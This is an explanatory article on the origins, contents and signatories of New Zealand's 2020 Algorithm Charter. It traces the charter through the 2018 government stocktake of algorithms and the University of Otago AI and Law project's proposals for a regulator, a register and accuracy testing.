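# The Otago Artificial Intelligence and Law Project and New Zealand's Algorithm Charter

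## What were the Otago project and the government's 2018 stocktake of algorithms?

The Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand, which the government launched in July 2020, is a voluntary set of commitments about how government agencies use algorithms. An algorithm here is a procedure that turns information about people or cases into a score, a ranking or a decision, for example to judge which visa applications need a closer look or which prisoners are likely to offend again. The charter followed a University of Otago research project, whose members wanted a public body to oversee such tools, and a 2018 government stocktake, in which 14 agencies described the algorithms they used.

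### The Otago project

The Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project, or the Otago project, brought together Colin Gavaghan from law, Alistair Knott from computer science, and James Maclaurin and John Zerilli from philosophy. Joy Liddicoat joined them as an author of the project's 2019 report. The New Zealand Law Foundation gave the project NZ$432,217, the "lion's share" of one of its research funds, according to the University of Otago (2019). The foundation's director, Lynda Hagen, said research was urgent because New Zealanders did not understand AI and its effects well.

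The project's first phase dealt with predictive algorithms in government, and the second with AI's effects on employment. A predictive algorithm learns from past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one. The term covers simple regression formulas as well as neural networks. In *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) preferred it to "AI", which they thought too vague for regulators to use. They started with government because a small country could change its own departments fairly easily. If anything, they considered regulation of Google and Facebook more urgent, but that would take long international negotiations.

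### Three controversies and a proposal

By 2018 three agencies had run into trouble over such tools, the first being the Ministry of Social Development. RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) described a plan by ministry officials to give all 60,000 children born in a year a score for their risk of abuse, then observe them for two years to see whether the predictions came true. The minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the plan, saying it treated children like lab rats.

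By September 2017, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public insurer for accidental injuries, had been using a model to profile its clients for three years. Knott called on ACC to account publicly for the tool and show that staff were not "passing the buck" to a machine, RNZ reported in *Is ACC 'passing the buck' with prediction based evaluations?* (2017).

The third case became public in April 2018. Immigration New Zealand had spent 18 months piloting a system that ranked people who had overstayed their visas by whom to pursue first. The immigration minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, learned of it from RNZ's journalists. RNZ's *Confirmation overstayers deported using profiling programme* (2018) listed ethnicity among the data the agency analysed. RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018) reported that Lees-Galloway paused the pilot on 9 April.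 He denied that it used race or nationality and called it a spreadsheet, "not modelling or a predictive tool". Both denials were complicated by official documents that RNZ (2018) reported on in July, which showed that one pilot had targeted Indian students and that staff had hoped to extend the work into a predictive model. The agency had scrapped the work by then.

On 19 April, ten days after the minister's decision, Otago project members Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli published a proposal, *Where did it algo wrong?*, on the current affairs site Pundit. They wrote that it was a good moment "to take stock", since perhaps nobody knew how many predictive systems the government was running. They wanted an agency that would publish a complete list of these systems, with each one's inputs, outputs and learning technique. The agency would also report how often each system's predictions were right,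 whether it showed bias against any social group, whether it could explain its decisions, and how staff learned to use it. In a press release published by Scoop the same day, *Now is the time to consider a regulatory body* (2018), Gavaghan complained that the public heard about these tools mainly through media "exposés".

The researchers left the form of the new body open. They thought it could sit inside Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, or form part of a digital programme at the Department of Internal Affairs. They also suggested looking at the "analytics centre of excellence", an idea then spreading among large companies.

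### Did the proposal lead to the stocktake?

Ministers announced the stocktake less than five weeks later, and Stats NZ and Internal Affairs ran it. The documents don't establish that the government was taking up the Otago idea, even in part, and support only a weaker conclusion.

The government and the Otago researchers were in contact. On 2 May, Clare Curran, the Minister for Government Digital Services, said she would formalise the government's relationship with Gavaghan's law and technology centre at Otago (New Zealand Government, *Government will move quickly on AI action plan*, 2018). On 7 May, University of Otago's *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018) described the April proposal and "subsequent discussions with central government", and reported that they had led to a new Centre for AI and Public Policy, which would include the project.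 The same day, four ministers met to discuss a common approach to digital and data issues, including the growing use of algorithms in decisions.

Officials put the stocktake to ministers on 14 May in a briefing, Stats NZ's *Review of Government Algorithms* (2018). They argued that many agencies already used algorithms to help make decisions, that no central record of these tools existed, and that the government had to make sure agencies used them ethically and without bias to keep public trust. They mentioned Otago once, in a passage on related work elsewhere in government, naming the new centre as a source of legal, ethical and policy advice. They did not mention the project or its April proposal in the released text, but Stats NZ withheld some passages, so the omission is not quite conclusive.

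The public explanation was similar. In *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake* (New Zealand Government, 23 May 2018), Curran and the Minister of Statistics, James Shaw, spoke of transparency and fairness, and pointed to New Zealand's Privacy Bill and the European data protection law due to take effect that week. A later account by Vince G. of Stats NZ, in *Special Topic Session (STS)*, attributed the stocktake to "concern about data use" and did not credit Otago.

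Others in government had also started before the researchers spoke up. RNZ's *Privacy Commissioner wants details of immigration data analysis* (2018) reports that the Privacy Commissioner, John Edwards, told RNZ on 6 April that his office was already studying predictive risk modelling across the public sector. The researchers' April call came before the stocktake, and ministers were dealing with people close to the call while officials planned the stocktake. The call may well have helped, but no document shows that it was the cause, and the immigration affair gave everyone involved the same reason to act.

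### How the stocktake worked

In June and July 2018, each of the 14 agencies assessed itself by answering a standard set of questions. The Government Chief Data Steward (the chief executive of Stats NZ) and the Government Chief Digital Officer (the head of Internal Affairs) published a summary on 25 October. The agencies included ACC, Inland Revenue, Customs, Police, Corrections and the main social ministries, as well as Stats NZ and Internal Affairs, the two organisations in charge of the stocktake.

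Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018) concentrates on "operational algorithms", meaning analytical processes that result in, or materially inform, decisions with a significant impact on individuals or groups. Two other kinds fell outside the main review:

- tools for research and policy development, such as forecasts of demand, because they do not directly affect anyone;
- business rules, meaning simple rules that people write and that leave little discretion, such as a program that works out weekly pay from hours and rates.

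Agencies described these only in general terms or by example. Gavaghan and colleagues later counted 32 algorithms in the report and found it inconsistent about what it included. It lists a police screening form for young offenders, which an officer fills in and adds up by hand, but omits the Automated Sexual Recidivism Scale, a computerised score developed for use in the corrections system.

Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Agency Submissions* (2018) reproduces the questionnaire's four questions about operational algorithms, which covered what the tools did, examples, who built them and what safeguards applied. None covered error rates. ACC reported in its answers that client satisfaction had risen from 68% to 78% since it began using a tool that predicts how long a claimant will need weekly payments. It also wrote that it did not try to isolate the effect of its algorithms, so the tool's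 contribution to the rise is unclear.

### One algorithm on the list: RoC*RoI

The Department of Corrections reported one operational algorithm, RoC*RoI, short for "risk of reconviction" multiplied by "risk of re-imprisonment". Justice Department psychologists developed it in the mid-1990s. It estimates the probability that an offender will return to prison for a new offence within five years.

About 30 variables go into the score. They include age, sex, age at first offence, the number and seriousness of convictions, and time already spent in prison. The method is logistic regression, a standard statistical technique. In its general form, the model multiplies each variable *x* by a weight *b* that analysts have fitted to the records of past offenders, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

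*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ))

According to Stats NZ, the score may influence how closely staff supervise someone on a community sentence, as well as a prisoner's security classification, entry to rehabilitation programmes and release on parole. Staff weigh it alongside the opinions of case managers, probation officers and psychologists.

Stats NZ offered two reassurances, neither of which settles much. One was that research shows even simple risk scales predict reoffending better than experts do. That research concerns such scales in general, and the case study gives no accuracy figure for RoC*RoI itself. The other was that ethnicity is not among the variables. However, *How fair is an algorithm?*, a commentary on the site Reimagining Social Work, pointed out that courts convict Māori more often than others for the same crimes. A score that relies on past convictions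 would then rate Māori as riskier without using ethnicity.

### What the stocktake found

Stats NZ compared the agencies' answers with the six Principles for the Safe and Effective Use of Data and Analytics, which Edwards and the Chief Data Steward had issued in May 2018. The principles have no legal force, and Edwards (2018), in *Panel Presentation by the Privacy Commissioner*, described them as a first step towards detailed guidelines.

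- *Deliver clear public benefit.* Every algorithm served a policy that was meant to benefit the public. But no agency mentioned seeking the views of the people its algorithms affected.
- *Maintain transparency.* Three-quarters of the agencies described their algorithms online, though some descriptions were highly technical and others hard to find.
- *Understand the limitations.* Only a minority had a formal way of considering an algorithm's limits during development, and few regularly reviewed the ones already in use.
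- *Retain human oversight.* People made almost all significant decisions. Stats NZ noted two exceptions, current or planned, both with a basis in legislation: Inland Revenue's deductions from wages or bank accounts for debts such as child support, and a bill to let the courts' systems collect fines automatically.
- *Ensure data is fit for purpose* and *focus on people.* Stats NZ took these two together and found "pockets of excellence" but no consistent procedures. It had not examined in detail how agencies handled personal data.

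The recommendations were mild, and many began with "consideration should be given". Stats NZ suggested formal policies on the balance between human and automated decisions, plainer public explanations, and regular reviews of algorithms behind significant decisions. It wanted agencies to hear from the people affected, to consider privacy, ethics and human rights when they built or bought a tool, and to include te ao Māori, the Māori world view, through partnership under the Treaty of Waitangi. It also suggested a centre of excellence to advise agencies, and access to experts outside government, but it did not propose a regulator.

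### The project's response

On 26 October, the day after publication, the Otago researchers responded in a statement (University of Otago, 2018). They welcomed the stocktake as an excellent initiative, but Maclaurin observed that a list is very different from an audit. He said the report contained almost nothing about how accurate the algorithms were or the kinds of errors they made. It discussed bias as a possibility but did not examine whether errors fell more heavily on some groups than on others, so readers could not judge fairness. He also asked whether an agency should use a tool that leaves the average person better off and a few outliers much worse off. He thought much of the report was in the language of cost-benefit analysis, which does not answer that question.

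Two further criticisms concerned the safeguards. Stats NZ had written about transparency as explaining how a system works in general, but someone who wants to appeal a decision needs to know how the system reached it. The report also promoted human oversight without making clear what the human should do. Zerilli asked whether it meant vetting the design, monitoring the system in use, or checking each decision. He warned that people can come to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations, and that a "human in the loop" then offers false reassurance.

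Knott liked the idea of a centre of excellence but wanted it to do more than advise. It should publish information about the government's algorithms and evaluate each one by answering four standard questions:

- How accurate are its decisions?
- Is there evidence of bias in relation to particular social groups?
- Can it explain its decisions?
- If staff use it to inform their own decisions, have they had training in it?

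These questions are nearly the same as the April ones. The stocktake had produced much of the list the researchers asked for, but it left these questions largely unanswered, and none of its recommendations would have required an agency to publish an error rate.

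## What does the charter commit agencies to, and which agencies signed it?

In June 2019, officials responded to the stocktake by recommending a voluntary charter and an effort to build skills among government data staff, and ministers agreed. In September, after consulting agencies, officials proposed modelling the charter on the government's earlier accessibility charter and giving agencies five years to improve. This history comes from Stats NZ's *An Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, a briefing of 13 February 2020 to the Minister of Statistics, James Shaw.

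### From draft to launch

Shaw released a one-page draft for public comment on 17 October 2019. Liz MacPherson, then the Chief Data Steward, told Global Government Forum that agencies still made relatively little use of sophisticated algorithms, which she saw as a chance to establish good practice early (*New Zealand launches draft algorithm charter for government agencies*, 2019).

The draft covered operational algorithms and similar techniques behind significant decisions. It had ten points, which data.govt.nz's *Draft algorithm charter* (2020), a page on the government's data website, reproduces. An agency that signed would:

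- explain how algorithms inform significant decisions, or be open about withholding the explanation, for example for national security;
- embed a te ao Māori perspective in developing or buying algorithms;
- take into account the perspectives of communities such as Pasifika, LGBTQI+ and disabled people;
- consult groups with an interest in the algorithms;
- publish how it collects and stores data;
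- offer technical information on request;
- build privacy, ethics and human rights into development and purchasing;
- review how its algorithms work in practice, and check for unintended consequences such as bias;
- have a robust way of peer-reviewing those findings;
- explain who is responsible for automated decisions and how to appeal to a human.

Consultation closed on 31 December with 34 submissions, 12 from individuals and 22 from organisations, including Microsoft, the Human Rights Commission and several universities. Most supported a charter, according to data.govt.nz's *Consultation and submissions summary*, but 14 thought gaining public trust would take more. Some warned that an agency could comply fully with the draft without being meaningfully transparent. Scope was the most awkward issue. Nine submitters wanted the charter to extend beyond operational algorithms, for instance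 to those used in research and policy, and three wanted to keep it limited to operational ones.

In the February briefing, Stats NZ proposed a compromise in which the charter would cover every new algorithm from the day an agency signed, and every existing one after five years. Stats NZ also planned to publish a quarterly list of new algorithms. The final charter contains neither the five-year deadline nor the list.

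### Why officials added a risk matrix

The Covid-19 lockdown delayed the work, and by July 2020 officials had changed their approach to scope. They explained why in data.govt.nz's *Finalising the work*, the briefing in which they sought Shaw's approval for release. Some members of the public worried that a narrow definition would suggest agencies need not follow good practice elsewhere. Many agencies worried that a broad scope would bring "significant compliance costs" and stifle innovation. The matrix was meant to satisfy both groups. The definition excluded no algorithms, but agencies could concentrate on those they judged most risky.

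A few agencies remained unhappy and asked for detailed definitions of the matrix's categories. Stats NZ replied that the charter was a public commitment, not a technical document, but promised a guide with worked examples. It also expected civil society groups to object that agencies would be judging their own risks. Its answer was that agencies knew their work best and "have the best interests of the public in mind", and that a review after one year would check how self-assessment was working. This was more a statement of trust than an argument, and the 2018 stocktake, which also relied on self-assessment, had produced very little about errors or bias.

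### The six commitments

The final text, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), has six headings, most of which echo the 2018 data principles.

- *Transparency.* Agencies clearly explain how algorithms inform decisions. This "may include" plain English documentation, information about the data and processes (unless a lawful restriction prevents it), and details of how the agency collects, secures and stores data.
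- *Partnership.* Agencies deliver clear public benefit through Treaty commitments. They do so by building a te ao Māori perspective into the way they develop and use algorithms, in keeping with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.
- *People.* Agencies identify and actively engage with people and groups who have an interest in algorithms, and consult those whom the algorithms affect.
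- *Data.* Agencies make sure data is fit for purpose by understanding its limitations and by identifying and managing bias.
- *Privacy, ethics and human rights.* Agencies regularly have algorithms peer reviewed for unintended consequences, and act on the results.
- *Human oversight.* Agencies name a contact for public inquiries, provide a channel for challenging or appealing decisions, and clearly explain what part humans play in them.

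The words "may include" apply only to the three examples under transparency. An agency must explain itself, but it can choose how, and publication is optional. The draft was firmer on this point and would have committed agencies to publish how they collect and store data and to provide technical information on request. The final text is stronger in other places because it adds the Treaty, the named contact and the duty to consult affected people.

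The commitments leave many of the questions the Otago researchers asked in 2018 unanswered. An agency must manage bias but need not publish a measure of it or an error rate. It must also explain what its staff do when an algorithm informs a decision, but the charter sets no minimum for what they should do.

### How the risk matrix works

How far the six commitments apply to a particular algorithm depends on a rating, which the agency works out for itself in three steps.

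1. It judges how likely an unintended harmful outcome is during standard operations: *improbable* (unlikely but possible), *occasional* (likely some of the time) or *probable* (likely to happen often).
2. It judges the impact. *Low* means that the effects are isolated "and/or" not serious, *moderate* that they reach a moderate number of people and/or are moderately severe, and *high* that they are widespread and/or serious.
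3. It finds the cell where the two judgements meet and reads off the overall risk. If the rating is low, the charter *could* be applied; if moderate, it *should* be; if high, it *must* be.

A signatory therefore promises to assess its algorithms, but is required to apply the six commitments only to those it rates as high risk. The February version would have applied the commitments to every new algorithm regardless of risk, but would have given agencies five years to deal with existing ones. The matrix applies to both new and existing algorithms.

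ACC's automatic approval of injury claims shows how much depends on judgement. When someone lodges a claim, statistical models produce scores that help to identify straightforward injuries. The system accepts those claims and refers the rest to staff. For example, accidents do not often cause hernias, so the system marks a hernia claim as complex and a staff member decides, as ACC explains in *How we assess claims* (2020). The system cannot decline a claim, according to ACC's *Claims approval technical summary*. ACC reported in *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience* that it was automatically approving 92% of general cover claims when it signed the charter.

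ACC does not appear to have published a rating for this system. ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2024) lists all the documents it considered relevant to its charter commitments, and none is a risk-matrix assessment. The following ratings are therefore illustrations and not ACC's own.

Two assessors could both follow the definitions and reach different results. Suppose the main harm to claimants is delay, when the system sends a simple claim to staff unnecessarily. An assessor who thinks this is rare and not serious would choose "improbable" and "low", the mildest combination in the matrix, so the charter *could* be applied. A second assessor might point out that the system handles nearly all general claims, so its effects are widespread. Because of the "and/or" in the definition, that is enough for a high impact even if each delay is minor. If unnecessary referrals also happen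 often, the result is the most severe combination, and the charter *must* be applied.

### What the charter lacks

The charter does not define "algorithm". The stated reason is that a very simple tool can do as much harm as a complex one, depending on its use. This is reasonable. RoC*RoI, the Corrections score that can influence parole, uses an old and simple statistical method, and a definition built around machine learning might have missed it. The drawback is that each agency decides which of its tools count as algorithms.

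The charter also has no legal force. It has no direct link to legislation, according to data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), which the consultancy Taylor Fry wrote. Stats NZ runs the charter but has no formal role in checking whether agencies comply. There are no penalties for breaking it, no regulator, and no requirement to contribute to a public register of algorithms. The charter leaves out Māori data sovereignty (Māori authority over data about Māori) as a complex matter that needs "separate consideration". In February 2020, Stats NZ told Shaw it was working on governance arrangements with the Data Iwi Leaders, who represent Māori tribes on data issues.

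Several submitters had asked for an oversight body, and Stats NZ explained in its briefing why it had not created one. New Zealand's public service is devolved, so each chief executive answers for the agency's decisions, including those that involve algorithms. The algorithms in the stocktake mostly supported services for which agencies were already accountable and had complaints procedures. The Ombudsman could investigate complaints about officials, and the Privacy Commissioner could deal with privacy. Stats NZ thought that agencies lacked consistency, and that having chief executives sign a common set of promises would provide it. Officials also feared that a broader scope would discourage agencies from signing.

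This argument is weaker for people who don't know that an algorithm affected them, because they have little reason to complain. In 2018, even the immigration minister learned of his own department's profiling pilot from journalists. The complaints system therefore depends on the transparency commitment, which is the one with optional wording.

The sharpest objection came from Te Mana Raraunga, a network of more than 100 Māori researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs. In its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter*, the network argued that a voluntary charter was unlikely to protect Māori. It wanted regulation that held agencies to account, provided redress, and included Māori in data governance at every level.

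The network thought it highly likely that algorithms would produce racial inequities, given how the state had treated Māori data in the past and the research on unfair algorithms. It argued that greater transparency would not solve this, because an agency can describe accurately what it has done without showing that it was ethical or acceptable to the people concerned. Individual privacy rights would not be enough either, since Māori also have collective interests in data. The network asked for regular reports on how algorithms affect Māori, and for Māori control over how algorithms use Māori data. It found the promise to embed a te ao Māori perspective unclear, and asked how anyone would monitor it.

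Officials addressed some of these criticisms by adding a reference to the Treaty, a channel for appeals and a stronger duty to consult. But the charter remained voluntary, which was the network's main complaint. Consultation also falls short of what the network wanted, because an agency can consult Māori and still make the decision alone.

### The signatories

Shaw launched the charter in late July 2020 with 21 signatories, all of which he named in *New Algorithm Charter a world-first*. The number had reached 27 by December 2021, according to the Year 1 Review. In June 2026 the official page, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, listed 29. Nine agencies had joined since the launch, and one original signatory, the Pike River Recovery Agency, was no longer on the list.

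| Function | Signed at launch | Added by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, housing and health | ACC; Social Development; Oranga Tamariki (children); Social Wellbeing Agency; Housing and Urban Development | Health; Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission; Institute for Public Health and Forensic Science |
| Justice, defence and foreign affairs | Corrections; Justice; Defence Force | Police; Foreign Affairs and Trade |
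| Education | Education | Tertiary Education Commission; Education Review Office |
| Tax, business, transport and environment | Inland Revenue; Transport; NZ Transport Agency; Land Information; Environment | Business, Innovation and Employment |
| Māori, Pacific peoples and women | Māori Development; Te Arawhiti (Māori–Crown relations); Pacific Peoples; Women | None |
| Central administration | Stats NZ; Internal Affairs; Pike River Recovery Agency (since removed) | Public Service Commission |

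The first signatories included some of the most important users of algorithms, such as ACC, Corrections, Inland Revenue and the Ministry of Social Development. But the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, which includes Immigration New Zealand, did not sign at launch, although the overstayer pilot had been one of the main controversies of 2018. Nor did the Ministry of Health or the police, whom privacy advocates had criticised in 2019 for introducing facial recognition without announcing it. A spokesman for Shaw's office said that no agency had ruled out signing (Global Government Forum, *New Zealand launches government algorithm standards*, 2020). All three have since joined.

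Taylor Fry interviewed one agency, which it did not name, that was known for sophisticated use of algorithms but had still not signed by December 2021. The agency doubted that it had the resources to comply, though Taylor Fry thought it might have overestimated the work involved. Most of the other non-signatories that Taylor Fry heard from made little use of algorithms.

Notable agencies still missing from the 2026 list include Customs, which took part in the 2018 stocktake, and the two main intelligence agencies. The heads of the intelligence agencies had told officials before the launch that their watchdog, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, already oversaw their algorithms rigorously enough.

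Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals, is not on the list either. Its *Appendix 8* (2024), part of an evaluation of two tools for ordering patients on waiting lists, names the Ministry of Health as the signatory for health. Health New Zealand regarded the charter's principles as useful guidance for its own algorithms but had not committed to following them.

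## How much of the charter can be traced to the Otago project?

The documents show two firm links between the charter and the Otago project. The charter cites the project's 2019 report twice, and officials had a University of Otago submission when they revised the draft. Neither link shows that the researchers shaped the six commitments, most of which have clearer sources elsewhere. The government also turned down what the researchers most wanted, an independent regulator.

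### Why the researchers wanted rules based on harm

The project published its report in the last week of May 2019. The report is mostly about predictive algorithms, but Gavaghan and colleagues warned against writing rules only for them. Their example was the Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool (YORST), the paper form that had seemed an odd inclusion in the government's stocktake.

Police introduced YORST in 2007. Its risk score comes from questions about matters such as a young person's friends, living situation and exposure to family violence. People designed the form by hand, without training a model on data. An external review in 2010 found that the factors YORST measures reliably indicate reoffending. The Otago researchers thought it suited its original purpose, managing the cases of young people at risk.

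Before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed using the score to help decide which serious young offenders to send to "boot camps". The form has no question about ethnicity, but Māori children are more likely to come from families reported to child protection services and to live in poor neighbourhoods, so the camps would probably have held a disproportionate number of Māori. Critics also objected that the policy would punish teenagers for the behaviour of those around them.

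The form itself had not changed, and a law about machine learning would not have covered it. Gavaghan and colleagues concluded that rules should often depend on the harm a tool can do, and that a new use of an old tool should trigger a new review. They still found the technical category useful for some purposes. For example, an evaluator can compare a prediction with what happened, but cannot do this for a system that only ranks patients for surgery by urgency.

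### Why human oversight and legal rights were not enough

Officials had strongly emphasised human oversight in the stocktake. Gavaghan warned in a University of Otago (2019) press release that keeping a "human in the loop" could be a "regulatory placebo", a measure that makes people feel protected without making them safer.

Zerilli had raised this worry in response to the stocktake, and the report supported it with decades of research into how people work with machines. When a system is usually right, its users stop checking it, and some trust it over other evidence, including their own senses. Gavaghan and colleagues reported that this affects experts as much as novices and that training does little to prevent it. The problem arises mainly with fairly good systems, because people don't come to depend on obviously bad ones. One of their examples was child protection software in Allegheny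 County, Pennsylvania. The writer Virginia Eubanks found that caseworkers there felt tempted to change their own risk estimates to match the model's. If caseworkers make those changes, their review adds very little beyond reassurance, and requiring it may be worse than having no such rule.

The researchers wanted people to keep a role in some decisions. They cited the psychologist Paul Meehl's thought experiment, in which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but that person has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Where human judgement adds something, they suggested that officials form their own view before seeing the score, but said researchers still had to test whether this works. Where a system is much more reliable than people, they thought it could be better to let it work alone and give staff the cases it can't handle.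 They thought ACC's claims system, which approves simple claims and refers the rest, had many of these virtues.

If Parliament gives a power to a particular official, the law also generally bars that official from handing it to someone else without authority. An official who simply rubber-stamps a score may be breaking that rule.

The researchers also had doubts about individual rights as a safeguard. New Zealanders already had a legal right to reasons for official decisions, and protection against discrimination and misuse of personal data. But people often don't know that an algorithm affected them, or lack the money and expertise to challenge it. Even a well-informed person can't detect bias against a group from their own case alone, because that requires comparing many cases.

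The law could also leave people without a remedy. In a 2010 case, the Privacy Commissioner found that a fully automated transfer of data between a debt collector and a credit reporter had broken the Privacy Act's accuracy principle. But the woman who complained could not show that the breach had harmed her, which the Act usually requires.

### The proposed regulator

Gavaghan and colleagues considered leaving supervision to existing watchdogs such as the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission. They saw three obstacles: agencies would have to deal with several bodies, the watchdogs would have a lot of extra work, and it was unclear whether any had the expertise to check an algorithm for accuracy or bias. The researchers were open to giving the job to an existing organisation, provided it got the resources.

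They sketched a review process that would work roughly as follows:

1. An agency that wants a new algorithm, or a new use for an old one, assesses the proposal internally. The model for this was the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework, a detailed questionnaire that the Ministry of Social Development created with Tim Dare of the University of Auckland.
2. The agency writes a report on accuracy, privacy, human rights and transparency. If the results are unsatisfactory, it revises the proposal and tries again.
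3. Once satisfied, the agency sends the regulator a report that includes an accuracy rating.
4. If the regulator sees no new risks, or thinks the agency is managing them, the proposal goes ahead. Otherwise the regulator can demand more information, set conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission.
5. The regulator keeps a register of the algorithms in use. Agencies continue to assess them and report back every year or every three years.
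6. The regulator publishes an annual report that lists each algorithm's inputs and outputs, except where this would help people to game the system.

On the day the report was released, the team added in The Conversation that public results should arguably cover particular groups as well as the whole population. Knott later explained why with the example of a system that overestimates the risk of reoffending for Māori and underestimates it for everyone else, errors that its average performance could hide.

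The researchers preferred a "relatively 'hard-edged'" regulator, meaning one that could demand answers and refuse permission. But they offered no detailed design and recommended only that the government "consider" creating one, partly because there were few foreign examples. They also thought a regulator with softer powers would be useful.

David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, thought the report understated the risks. In the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that inspecting an algorithm against a set of rules could not show whether it worked. He wanted a regulator, similar to those for medicines, that would require independent studies and could stop government agencies from using an algorithm. This is a fair criticism of the Otago process, because each agency would supply the accuracy rating for its own tool.

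### What the official documents show

Officials settled on a charter soon after the Otago report appeared. The university announced the report on 27 May, and Stats NZ's *Responding to the Algorithm Assessment report* (2019), the briefing that set out the government's options, is dated 6 June. By then officials had already consulted informally with agencies that held a lot of data. In a later briefing on data.govt.nz, they listed the June options as a mandated action plan, a voluntary charter and an initiative to improve data ethics among analysts, with no mention of a regulator. Given the dates, the report probably had little influence on the idea of a charter.

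When the draft came out in October, the Government Chief Data Steward's *Improving Government Algorithm Transparency and Accountability* (2019) presented it as a response to the stocktake and did not mention Otago. The announcement, data.govt.nz's *Charter helps to increase government algorithm transparency*, also referred to "growing calls for more transparency". It did not credit anyone by name, and the Otago researchers were among several groups who had made such calls.

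The first firm link is the university's submission on the draft charter. In the summary of submissions on data.govt.nz, officials quoted Otago's request for a new regulatory body that would write guidelines, review agencies' internal evaluations, keep a register, publish an annual report and monitor the effects of algorithms. They attributed the submission to the university without naming the writers. The list of functions matches the one in the 2019 report almost word for word, so the writers were probably project members, or at least people working from the report.

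Stats NZ sent that summary to Shaw in February 2020 with the revised charter. The briefing does not mention Otago, but officials responded to the general demand for oversight. They declined to create a new organisation and instead required each signatory to name a contact and provide a channel for appeals. They also acknowledged that the public wanted a central point for monitoring and reporting, so they proposed a quarterly list of new algorithms, which they later dropped. The list would have been the closest part of the charter to the Otago register, though it would initially have left out existing algorithms and officials did not promise performance figures.

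Officials relied on existing complaints bodies, but this did not address the researchers' point about expertise. A body that can investigate how an agency treated someone may lack the expertise to test a statistical model for errors that affect one group more than others.

The second link is a pair of citations in the final charter that are not in the February text. In the July briefing on data.govt.nz, officials said they had added a short discussion of definitions to the front page, "referencing other sources", because the question was complex. In it, the charter on data.govt.nz recommends the Otago report as a "good discussion" of the types of predictive algorithm and the difficulty of defining them.

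The charter's drafters seem to have used the Otago report, as well as citing it, for their examples of algorithms. The charter lists regression models, decision trees, neural networks and Bayesian models, which are the main techniques the Otago researchers explain in their first chapter, in the same order. But the charter reserves the phrase "machine learning" for the more complex algorithms, whereas Gavaghan and colleagues insisted that even regression is fundamentally a machine learning technique.

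The other citation is in a list of six "foundations", which also includes the 2018 data principles and the Ministry of Social Development's framework. According to the charter, it "works together with" these tools, networks and research. The citation acknowledges the report but does not show what, if anything, the drafters took from it.

The six commitments were almost in their final form in February, before officials added either citation. The citations are therefore good evidence of influence only on the introductory discussion, although the drafters may have read the report earlier.

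Knott saw a larger role for the project, saying the government released the charter "in response to our report, and to other studies". He thought the charter addressed the project's recommendations on transparency and human use of algorithms, and included general suggestions about bias. He was well placed to know about the project's dealings with officials, but he also had an interest in its success, and the government's documents consistently begin their accounts of the charter with the stocktake.

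### Where the commitments came from

The charter's best-documented source is the 2018 data principles. The February briefing lists "clearer alignment" with them among the changes to the draft, and five of the six principles reappear in the commitments almost word for word.

The remaining principle, on understanding the limitations of analytics, became narrower in the charter, where signatories promise to understand the limitations of their *data*. They also promise to have algorithms peer reviewed for unintended consequences. This might reveal a high error rate, but the charter does not specifically require anyone to measure error rates. Accuracy was the Otago researchers' most persistent concern, so wording closer to the original principle would have suited them better.

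The heading on privacy, ethics and human rights has a different history. The October draft already said that agencies would make sure such "considerations" were "integrated" into the development of algorithms. The Human Rights Commission's submission proposed similar wording that replaced "considerations" with "obligations" and added "safeguarded". The final charter uses "safeguarded" but not "obligations". The drafters seem to have adopted one of the commission's two changes, although no document confirms this.

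The other commitments also have earlier or competing sources. In the 2018 stocktake, officials had recommended including a te ao Māori perspective, as Gavaghan and colleagues acknowledged. The October draft, written before anyone made a submission, promised to explain how people could challenge a decision or appeal to a human. InternetNZ, the non-profit that manages the .nz domain, then asked for guidance on a right to appeal and for an agency to hear appeals.

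Otago was also not alone in wanting oversight. Ten of the 34 submissions suggested a group or entity to advise agencies and make their practice more consistent. The proposals ranged from a central list of algorithms to reviews by the Ombudsman and, at the stronger end, a new regulatory body. Transparency International New Zealand, an anti-corruption group, separately asked for a central register. If the charter had included a register or an oversight body, Otago and several others would have had a good claim to some of the credit.

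### The recommendations compared

The table compares the main Otago proposals with the final charter. "Resemblance" means the two are similar but no document shows that the drafters took the point from Otago.

| Otago proposal | In the charter? | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Base rules on harm as well as technology | Adopted: the risk matrix considers likelihood and impact | Citation covers definitions; resemblance on the matrix |
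| Consult Māori and others affected | Adopted, without a share in decisions | Resemblance; the stocktake and other submissions are clearer sources |
| Explain decisions in terms people understand | Partly: agencies explain how algorithms inform decisions, but technical detail is optional | Resemblance; the wording follows the 2018 data principles |
| Allow human review where suitable, and tell people when a decision is automated | Partly: there is an appeal channel, but no duty to notify each person | Officials offered the channel in reply to calls for oversight, including Otago's |
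| Test accuracy and publish the results | Absent | None |
| Keep a public register | Absent | Officials planned a limited list in response to submissions, then dropped it |
| Create an independent regulator | Absent | Officials considered the general idea and declined |
| Publish an annual report on all algorithms | Absent; the charter promises only a review of itself after a year | None, though Otago's submission asked for one |

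The first row concerns the charter's statement that risks are "largely unrelated" to the type of algorithm. This is very close to the lesson the researchers drew from YORST, and it comes directly after the citation of their report, so the report very likely helped shape it. But officials had already defined operational algorithms by their impact in 2018, and they presented the matrix to Shaw as a compromise over scope.

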